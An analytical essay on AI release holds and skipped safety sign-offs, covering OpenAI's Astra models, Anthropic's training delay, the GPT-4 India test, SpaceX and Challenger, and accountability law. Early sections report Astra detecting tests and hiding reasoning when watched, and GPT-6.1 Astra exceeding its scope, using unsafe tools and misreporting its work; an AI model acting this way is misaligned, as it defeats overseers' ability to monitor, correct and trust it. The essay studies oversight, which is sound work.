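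OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers could use the full cyber capabilities. No approval is known to have been missing. Tests had found a dangerous ability, so OpenAI restricted access to it and released the rest.

On 5 November, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it also rated as Critical. CNA reports that selected customers doing authorized security work got it first, and the rest of the program's approved customers were to follow over the coming weeks. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to help develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The company had sent 304 critical findings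 to Linux's maintainers, along with proposed fixes.

Those figures suggest that OpenAI should add customers as repairs reach users, rather than after a fixed number of weeks. The vetted preview is useful because defenders can repair flaws before more people have the tool, and a fixed period may be too short if volunteers have hundreds of patches to check.

For hacking, the public release of Astra was compatible with the hold as long as the refusals work. But Astra may also behave differently when it is being watched. The 80,000 Hours podcast *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. It also reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe. This is a second-hand account from people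 who think AI development is moving too fast, and the testers' own report may have used "safe" in a narrower sense. If the account is accurate, though, the restriction on hacking did not address the testers' main worry, because a model that behaves well only under observation is a risk to anyone who lets it work unsupervised.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, as early as October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its scope and at reporting its work honestly. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

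The model had failed a test, and a deputy's signature could not have fixed that. A partial release would not have helped much either. Vetted partners would have met the same behavior in ordinary work, and filtering some topics would not have stopped the model from misreporting on others. Internal use would have exposed OpenAI's own systems to the same problem. OpenAI was therefore right to release nothing, and customers lost little because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

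OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. Any such version is a new candidate and needs a full review, even if it shares its name and most of its weights with the earlier one. It should at least match GPT-6 Astra on the two tests that its predecessor failed. That may not be enough, because a model can improve on an earlier one and still be unsafe.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (June 2025), Newman, Raman and colleagues argued that developers had to learn to refuse releases as their models approached risk thresholds. The clearest refusal of 2026 was the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, although the model failed because of its behavior, not because it crossed a threshold. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. This is a healthy view, because researchers will hesitate to recommend a refusal if their company treats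 every one as a crisis.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, although it was not waiting for a sign-off. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters that make its most sensitive models harder to steal. According to Mathur, it has also repaired over 18,000 security problems that it discovered in its own systems.

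An advantage of holding a model before training rather than before release is that there is no finished model to steal and no sales team invested in a launch. But a hold before training is also harder for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. The article also notes that Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month in its 26 October filing, five weeks before Amodei publicly presented the delay as a safety measure.

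The filing makes the delay more believable because, as the article acknowledges, a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The complaint about who decides is stronger, because Anthropic has not published a test for its January review. The company could state, for instance, which attacks its new clusters must withstand before training begins.

Anthropic's separate pause on general releases is closer to a failed test, because its misuse classifiers had not reached the required standard. Amodei did not name the models concerned or say when the pause began in the passage on it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. If the pause had already started, Anthropic should explain why these models were exempt. If it started later, their release is not evidence about the pause.

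The two models show that Anthropic kept competing during the training delay, but they don't undermine the delay, which concerns a successor that does not exist yet. After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi had suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until about the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Such an arrangement might make holds easier for both companies, but it would end when a competitor launched, whether or not the safety work was finished.

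METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have evaluators inside Anthropic with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". These evaluators could answer much of the criticism by recording the planned start of training and the conditions for beginning it, then reporting in January whether Anthropic had met them.

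## Releases that went ahead without the sign-off

Companies and officials announced the holds of 2026, but a company that releases a product without a required sign-off has no reason to announce it. The known cases therefore come from ousted directors, former employees, lawsuits, regulators and accident inquiries. In AI, the best-reported cases all concern one review board that Microsoft and OpenAI ran together. Spaceflight cases are better documented because regulators and investigators could demand records. Nobody openly used an emergency override in any of these cases. They also differ from the release of GPT-4o, whose testing was rushed but took place.

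### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new uses of OpenAI's models before they reached users. In late 2022, before GPT-4 was released, Microsoft tested it with users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025), which retells part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes this test as the model's first use outside OpenAI's controlled environment.

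Microsoft ran the test, but nobody has publicly named the person who decided to run it. Accounts of Altman's role differ. thezvi's *OpenAI #12*, a critical commentary on Hagey's reporting, claims that he allowed the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, claims only that he failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the missing approval. The narrower claim is safer because failing to report a partner's breach is different from authorizing it.

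The directors received no official notice of the test at the time and learned of it informally. The public learned of it in June 2024 from Kevin Roose's New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that some had used GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

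This reversal makes the missing review the best-established fact in the group, because the evidence for it no longer depends on Altman's critics. The reversal also suggests poor record-keeping. With a log of which model each group of users received, Microsoft's spokesman could have checked his answer before giving it.

Kokotajlo also said the safety board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after hearing that the chatbot was behaving strangely. Microsoft opened the chatbot to the public in February 2023, and within days users were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. Nobody can show that a review before the Indian test would have prevented this, but the test gave Microsoft an early warning that a working safety board could have acted on.

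thezvi suggests that the harm may be lasting, because accounts of the chatbot's behavior entered the data on which developers train later models. This is possible but speculative, and the public launch probably contributed far more of that material than the test in India did.

### Three features and one approval

The second dispute concerns three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4 that also needed the joint board's approval. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

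thezvi treats the statement as one of several lies. The published accounts support a weaker conclusion, that it was false. They do not establish whether Altman knew this or was repeating someone else's mistake, or whether the two unapproved features reached users. Nor do the retellings corroborate one another, because they all draw on Hagey.

The discovery added to the distrust that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, after most employees threatened to leave. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified similarly in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra quoted her as saying, "We had real doubts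 that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman after the firing, replied to Toner that a law firm's review had found the old board's decision was not based on concerns about product safety. That may well be true, since even thezvi, who thinks the firing was justified, says the directors acted because of ordinary executive misconduct. But Taylor's reply is about the directors' motives and doesn't address how many features the safety board had approved.

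### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, in November 2023. The dispute is over whether the model had to go to the joint safety board at all. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided it did not have to. She checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

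Murati is a credible witness on this point. She testified under oath about a conversation of her own, and according to thezvi's summary of Hagey's earlier reporting, the company's head lawyer denied giving the advice. In 2023 she also sided with the employees who wanted Altman back, so she was not simply his opponent. However, much of the evidence may come from her. A dossier compiled by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who fired Altman, relied heavily on her screenshots, and thezvi presumes that she was a source for Hagey too.

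Her reported testimony is about what Altman told her, so it does not show that the model skipped the review. The claim that it did came from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who asked David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume it was true. On that assumption, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's motive is a reason to be wary of his lawyer's version, but it does not explain what Murati said. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle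 what Altman told Murati.

Exempting GPT-4 Turbo from safety board review may have been justified. thezvi calls the idea "not crazy", and the public had been using GPT-4 for months. If so, Altman could have argued for an exemption in his own name. Attributing the decision to the lawyers made it look as though someone independent had already considered the question.

### SpaceX's SN8 flight

On 9 December 2020, SpaceX flew SN8, a prototype of its Starship rocket, from Boca Chica, Texas. Its license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required the risk to the public to stay within a legal limit. SpaceX had not shown that it met the limit for the blast wave from a possible explosion, which some weather can make more dangerous at a distance. It had asked for a waiver, and the FAA had refused.

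Joey Roulette reported in The Verge in June 2021 that SpaceX's staff had launched a rocket minutes after an FAA inspector warned them by phone that a launch would violate the license. SpaceX explained that its staff had assumed the inspector did not have the latest information. If they believed that, they could have stopped the countdown and sent the inspector the new data.

The rocket exploded on landing, but nobody was hurt. The FAA suspended tests at the site that could affect public safety until SpaceX had investigated the violation and the agency had approved the company's corrective actions. The agency announced no fine in its public statement in February 2021. The head of the FAA's space division wrote to SpaceX that its conduct was inconsistent with a strong safety culture.

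In March 2021, the FAA began requiring an inspector on site for Starship flights. On 29 March, SpaceX postponed its next flight by a day because the inspector could not reach Boca Chica in time.

### SpaceX's two launches in 2023

Two of SpaceX's 2023 launches are closer to the case of a late approver. In May, the company asked the FAA to change its license for Cape Canaveral so that it could use a new control room and skip the poll two hours before liftoff in which launch teams confirm that they are ready. The FAA had not approved either change by 18 June, when SpaceX launched a communications satellite from the new control room without the poll. In July, SpaceX asked to add a new propellant storage site to its license for the neighboring Kennedy Space Center. It used the site for a launch on 28 July, before the FAA had approved the change.

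In September 2024, the FAA proposed fines of $350,000 for alleged violations in the first launch and $283,009 for those in the second. SpaceX denied breaking any rules. It complained in a letter to congressional leaders that the FAA could not process even minor license changes in time, and Musk threatened to sue the agency.

SpaceX may be right that the FAA was slow, but a slow regulator was no reason to drop the poll. The company could have kept holding it until the FAA answered. The proposed fines were also too small to make waiting worthwhile. Together they came to less than 1% of the list price of one Falcon 9 launch, about $67 million at the time. (Penalties for AI developers are a separate matter, covered in the next section.)

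### The Challenger teleconference

The Challenger launch is the best documented case because a presidential commission, the Rogers Commission, took sworn testimony from the people involved. This account is based on its 1986 report. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and NASA relied on its recommendation about whether they were ready to fly. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers and managers held a teleconference with NASA officials about the unusual cold forecast for the next morning's launch.

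The engineers worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the boosters, because cold makes them respond more slowly. Thiokol recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Every forecast for the morning was well below that.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, challenged the recommendation and asked when Thiokol wanted him to launch, "next April?" George Hardy, another NASA official, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy had a serious technical argument that the link between cold and damage looked weak, because hot gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F.

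The engineers compared only flights with damaged seals, which made the link between cold and damage look weaker than it was. The Commission later added the undamaged flights, using figures NASA and Thiokol already had on the night of the call. It found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately but took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, again argued against a launch. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend a launch, without asking the engineers to vote. Thiokol rejoined the call and sent NASA a signed page that described the temperature data as "not conclusive".

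Lund later told the Commission that the question had changed and "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready," which Thiokol's engineers couldn't do. Mulloy maintained that he had only tested the reasoning behind the advice, as NASA officials normally did. The Commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

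Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died. The shuttles did not fly again for more than two and a half years. The senior officials who made the final launch decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected.

### Four ways past a gate

Each of these cases involved at least one of four steps, most of which can look like ordinary administration to someone who sees only the result.

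People may **declare the approval unnecessary**, as Altman reportedly did with GPT-4 Turbo. SpaceX did much the same when it dropped the readiness poll before the FAA had agreed to the change. Anyone who hears that a release is exempt should ask who decided this and where they recorded it. Murati found after one conversation with the general counsel that his account didn't match Altman's. A stronger safeguard is to accept an exemption only in writing from whoever has the authority to interpret the rule. In ambiguous cases at OpenAI today, that is the Safety Advisory Group, so a message relaying the lawyers' view would not be enough.

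People may also **stretch an earlier approval to cover something new**. A director who knows that the safety board approved one GPT-4 feature can easily assume that it approved the other two. A license for one control room can likewise seem to cover a second one with the same equipment. The shuttle program relied on its earlier safe flights in a similar way. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches because of damage to an O-ring, but Mulloy waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's last. Each safe return made the next waiver look more reasonable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

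Toner exposed the gap by comparing what Altman had told the directors with what the safety board had approved. An approval should therefore name the exact model version, feature and group of users it covers. If the sign-off for a preview to 20 banks contains those details, it clearly doesn't permit a public launch.

Someone may **report silence to their superiors as consent**. When Thiokol rejoined the Challenger call, Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. The engineers had already argued their case to their own managers and lost. Reinartz considered the dispute resolved, so he did not tell the officials above him in the launch chain about it. In the India case, OpenAI's directors heard nothing about a missing approval and had no reason to suspect one.

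A senior person can counter this by asking "Who objected, and who hasn't answered?" instead of "Does anyone object?" The request for a decision should list every required approver's answer, with "none" for anyone who hasn't answered, and describe any objections that were withdrawn or overruled. The decision-maker should also be able to speak to the person who objected. If the officials responsible for Challenger had called Boisjoly that night, they would have learned that he had not changed his mind.

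Finally, people may **reverse the burden of proof**. On the Challenger call, the engineers had to prove that the seals would fail, while nobody had to show that they would work. The engineers could not prove it because nobody had tested the seals in flight at such low temperatures. That missing data should have counted against the launch. SpaceX similarly launched SN8 without showing that the blast risk was within the limit.

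A safety condition remains unmet until evidence shows otherwise, even if nobody has shown the system to be dangerous. Managers can fairly object that no engineer can prove a rocket or an AI model completely safe, but a specific condition, written before the results arrive, doesn't require that proof. For example, a team can show that a filter blocks a stated share of attacks. OpenAI rightly kept the burden of proof on showing safety with Astra in August 2026, when doubt alone was enough for it to tighten its controls.

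These steps can also reinforce one another. Once Thiokol's managers accepted that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, they could sign a recommendation to launch. The signed recommendation then allowed Reinartz to regard the matter as closed.

### How far the cases can be trusted as a guide

Five episodes from AI and spaceflight, plus one disputed claim about GPT-4 Turbo, aren't enough to estimate how often companies skip a sign-off. The sample is also skewed because it includes only cases that became known. If a launch team skipped a review and nothing went wrong, probably only that team knows. So these cases can't be used to work out how often a skipped review leads to harm, or which of the four steps is most common.

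The AI evidence is weaker than the rest. Microsoft has confirmed that the India test went ahead without a review, but no minutes or approval records from the Deployment Safety Board are public. The evidence about the disputes over GPT-4's features and GPT-4 Turbo comes from people who had fallen out with Altman or had reason to distrust him. Their accounts are consistent with each other and may be right, but the board's own records would be much better evidence.

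A harmless outcome is weak evidence that a decision was sound. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger was lost. Suppose each of ten models has a 2% chance of a serious defect, the figure from the earlier invented example, and the developer skips the review every time. There is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none has such a defect, and the developer could easily conclude that the reviews had been a waste of time.

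A disaster doesn't prove that a decision was bad either, since a careful team can be unlucky. The decision to launch Challenger was bad because people knew the night before that the forecast was below the engineers' temperature limit, and nobody had produced new evidence that the seals would work.

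## Recording the decision and answering for it

The Rogers Commission could reconstruct the Challenger teleconference because it had the power to question everyone who took part. A launch team at an AI company may never face such questioning, so it should record at the time who made the decision, what they knew and whose approval was missing. Without that record, people will argue later about who was responsible, and they could easily blame the absent approver.

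### Who answers for what

The person who decides to release a model without a required sign-off is responsible for the release, because they knew the approval was missing and could have waited. If a deputy makes the decision, the deputy is responsible, provided they had the evidence and were free to refuse. Whoever signs a decision to delay the release is also responsible for that decision, including any harm the delay causes. Colleagues should judge either decision by what the person knew at the time.

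An approver who consents to a release answers for the judgment that the model meets the condition. A decision-maker can't shift that responsibility onto an approver who never replied, because that approver made no judgment. The approver may still have neglected their duty to review, and they answer for that if the request reached them, they had the evidence and enough time, and they neither replied nor arranged cover.

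In the invented example, the executive should have ruled on Monday as promised. But if the deputy had released the model that night, the executive's absence on a plane would not have counted as consent.

The claim of shared blame is stronger when the standing rule fails open. Suppose a reviewer has read the evidence, thinks the model is dangerous, and knows that it will ship unless she objects. If she stays silent, she shares responsibility for the harm even though she never approved the release. Under a rule that fails closed, she could expect her silence to stop the launch, so anyone who launches anyway can't pass the blame to her. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to the first case, because its members know that leadership may proceed without their advice. A reviewer's fault doesn't reduce the decision-maker's responsibility.

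If the approver's post was empty, the executive who should have filled it or named a deputy answers for the gap. Leaving a post empty for two months is a management decision, unlike an absence caused by illness.

Directors are accountable for whether the company has workable rules and for what they do when they learn of a breach. OpenAI's directors could hardly have stopped the GPT-4 test in India, because nobody told them about it. But a board fails at its job if it never asks which approvals were missing, or if it reads "released without biology approval" and does nothing.

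### A record of the hold

The decision-maker should complete the record before the release or hold takes effect, and add later corrections as dated entries without changing the original. For Tuesday's hold, the second deputy could write the following.

| Entry | What the second deputy records | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Hold on the public launch of version 7.3, signed Tuesday 07:00 | Server logs, to confirm that the public never got access |
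| Approvals required, and the state of each | Biology evaluator: incomplete. Executive: unreachable until 13:00. | The company's rules and the evaluator's messages |
| Other reviews | Internal safety group: recommends release. Government testers: not finished, due Thursday. Neither is binding. | The group's recommendation and the testing agreement |
| Attempts to reach approvers | The coordinator contacted the evaluator on Friday and Monday, called the executive's office on Monday at 20:00, and tried the first deputy from 20:15 to 21:00. | Phone and message logs |
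| Evidence seen | All results except two biology tests | Which files the deputy opened, and when |
| Dissent | The head of product thinks the two tests are unlikely to change the result. | Whether the head of product accepts this summary |
| Residual risk accepted | None for a public launch. Employees keep their access under the executive's earlier approval. | The earlier approval |
| Conditions for release or withdrawal | Release needs a report that finds no serious biological risk, and the signature of someone who has read it. Employees lose access if the evaluator reports a serious danger. | Whether the hold ended on these terms |
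| Later review | Thursday 17:00, by the executive | Whether the review took place |

When OpenAI justifies accepting a model's risks under its Frontier Governance Framework, it also lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. Similar conditions are a good basis for the record's withdrawal entry. But a company could write a thorough justification without mentioning that a reviewer never answered, so the record should list the approvals separately.

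### A record of an override

Suppose instead that a cyberattack shuts down systems at 12 hospitals on Tuesday morning, and only the new model can find the flaw the attackers are using. The chief executive, who is senior to the executive on the flight, releases the model to the hospitals' security teams. The public launch stays on hold.

| Entry | What the chief executive records | What a reader can check |
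|---|---|---|
| Decision | Released without biology approval: version 7.3, to security teams at 12 hospitals, Tuesday 09:40. The head of safety research also authorized it. | Whether two people used their own credentials, and whether anyone else got access |
| Emergency | The current model failed to find the flaw. The new one found it at 09:10 on a copy of the hospitals' software. | The hospitals' incident reports and the saved test results |
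| Approvals required, and the state of each | Biology evaluator: incomplete. Executive: unreachable until 13:00. | The evaluator's messages and the flight's arrival time |
| Attempts to reach approvers | At 09:15 the evaluator's second contact said the tests could not finish before Thursday. The executive's phone was off at 09:20. | The evaluator's own note of the call, and phone logs |
| Evidence seen | All results except two biology tests | Which files the chief executive opened, and when |
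| Dissent | The evaluator's contact advised against any outside access before Thursday. | Whether the contact accepts this summary |
| Residual risk accepted | Someone with a hospital account, possibly a stolen one, could get help with a biological weapon. The chief executive accepts this risk. | Whether the rules let the chief executive accept it |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Access ends when the hospitals recover, if a dangerous biology answer gets past the filters, or on Friday at 17:00 at the latest. | Server logs |
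| Later review | Thursday 10:00, by a director who took no part and can order withdrawal | The director's written finding |

A reader can check the facts in both records without being able to evaluate the model. For the override, the reader must also judge whether the emergency justified the risk, and the recorded times help with that. If the chief executive wrote the emergency entry at noon, it may be an excuse for a release that had already happened. Neither record proves that the person who signed understood the evidence.

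Such a candid record could help someone sue the company. But a company without records may deny something that turns out to be true, as Microsoft did over the Indian test. A record made at the time is also good evidence that the company acted honestly, which matters under the state laws on false statements.

### Fines under state and European law

Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own published framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

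The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exemption for breaking the framework. Suppose a company releases a model and announces that it followed its framework, honestly but wrongly believing that its biology approver had signed. It may avoid a penalty for the announcement and still face one for the release. If it knew the approval was missing, it could be penalized for both.

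The fine is too small to make a company wait. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists among the changes to the bill a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In the invented example, delay costs a company $3 million a day, or $1 million every eight hours. A court order or damage to its reputation might matter more.

It is also unclear which of OpenAI's rules the California penalty covers. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law, but that document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the approval procedure. The attorney general could argue that the reference makes the procedure part of the designated framework, while OpenAI could reply that referring to the procedure doesn't make it a legal commitment.

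Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties start a year later. In the engrossed bill, which predates the signed law, these include following a published framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires each large developer to give the state a first, second and third contact for inquiries from 2027. A company should keep a similar list for its own approvers.

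New York's RAISE Act can't yet penalize a release either, because it takes effect on the same day. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the governor approved the act on condition that it be amended, and New York and California initially differed over penalties. Older summaries may be out of date, so a company should take New York's maximum fines from the amended act.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so a company should check the figure in the current text. Breaking the voluntary Code of Practice does not itself incur the fine, but a signatory that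 ignored the Code's release conditions would need another way to show that it had complied with the Act.

### Lawsuits and negligence

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court is publicly known to have penalized a frontier developer over a release decision. The closest case is the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. The suit alleges public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*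 (2026), so the total would depend on how the court counts violations.

OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case is about testing rather than a release, so a ruling may not settle what happens when a sign-off is missing. But one of the state's arguments could also apply to releases. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A company that launched a model knowing its biology review was unfinished would also struggle to argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable.

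Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The claims include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold Altman personally liable, so an executive can't assume that only the company will be sued. But these are allegations, and the case is not about a skipped approval.

To win a negligence claim, someone harmed by a model generally has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. A missing sign-off would help show a failure to take reasonable care, because the developer ignored a precaution it had considered necessary. It is much less certain whether a developer owes a duty of care to a stranger attacked by one of its users, and whether the user's crime breaks the chain of causation.

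The injured person would also have to show that the review would probably have prevented the harm. A company whose biology team was too understaffed to catch most defects could argue that skipping the team's review made no difference. The injured person could answer that the understaffing was itself negligent.

### Who could notice before the release

Employees are the people most likely to notice a missing sign-off in time. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

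The protection is weaker before the launch than after it. It covers reports that the company "has violated" the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. On Monday night, a company that merely plans to launch without the biology report may not have violated the law yet. The employee would then have to show reasonable cause to believe such a danger existed, or rely on California's general whistleblower law. The definition of who is protected may also leave out the launch coordinator, who knows which signatures are missing. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections, which could exclude the outside evaluator's staff.

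Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company updates the person who reported every month and shares reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except anyone accused in the report. A warning made the day before a launch could therefore reach the board three months after it. A faster route to the board's safety committee would fix this. Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations of its policy, which could help someone who isn't sure whether a sign-off is required.

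A company could send its board committee the list of outstanding approvals whenever it asks an executive for a release decision, so that the committee learns of a missing sign-off before the release. The committee would not have to approve the release, but its members could call the executive before the launch.

Independent audits will usually find a missing sign-off only after the model has been released. Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring annual audits from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed bill, the auditor reports material departures from the law's requirements and assesses whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff to meet those requirements. The auditor could therefore discover that an approver has no deputy before one is needed for the next launch. The company may not make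 the auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

A company can also review its own compliance. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay, judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but an auditor should check how often a company misses a deadline and then relaxes it.

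Embedded evaluators could notice a missing sign-off before release, depending on their access. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators can follow deployment decisions, speak directly to employees and report incidents, and it accepts that their presence does not reduce its own responsibility. But there are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report it.

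The evaluators' independence also needs monitoring. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture is large enough that the arrangement need not make it dependent on Anthropic, but the two companies should publish how much of the evaluators' work Anthropic pays for.

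OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it falls short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models might covertly work against their developers. They may well never see a release approval. If an employee told them that an approval was missing, they could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or they established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, they could still report that OpenAI had declined.

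Neither company has announced that its embedded evaluators can stop a launch. A developer could still give these evaluators read access to the release gate's log and let them alert the board's safety committee as soon as a release is scheduled without a required signature.
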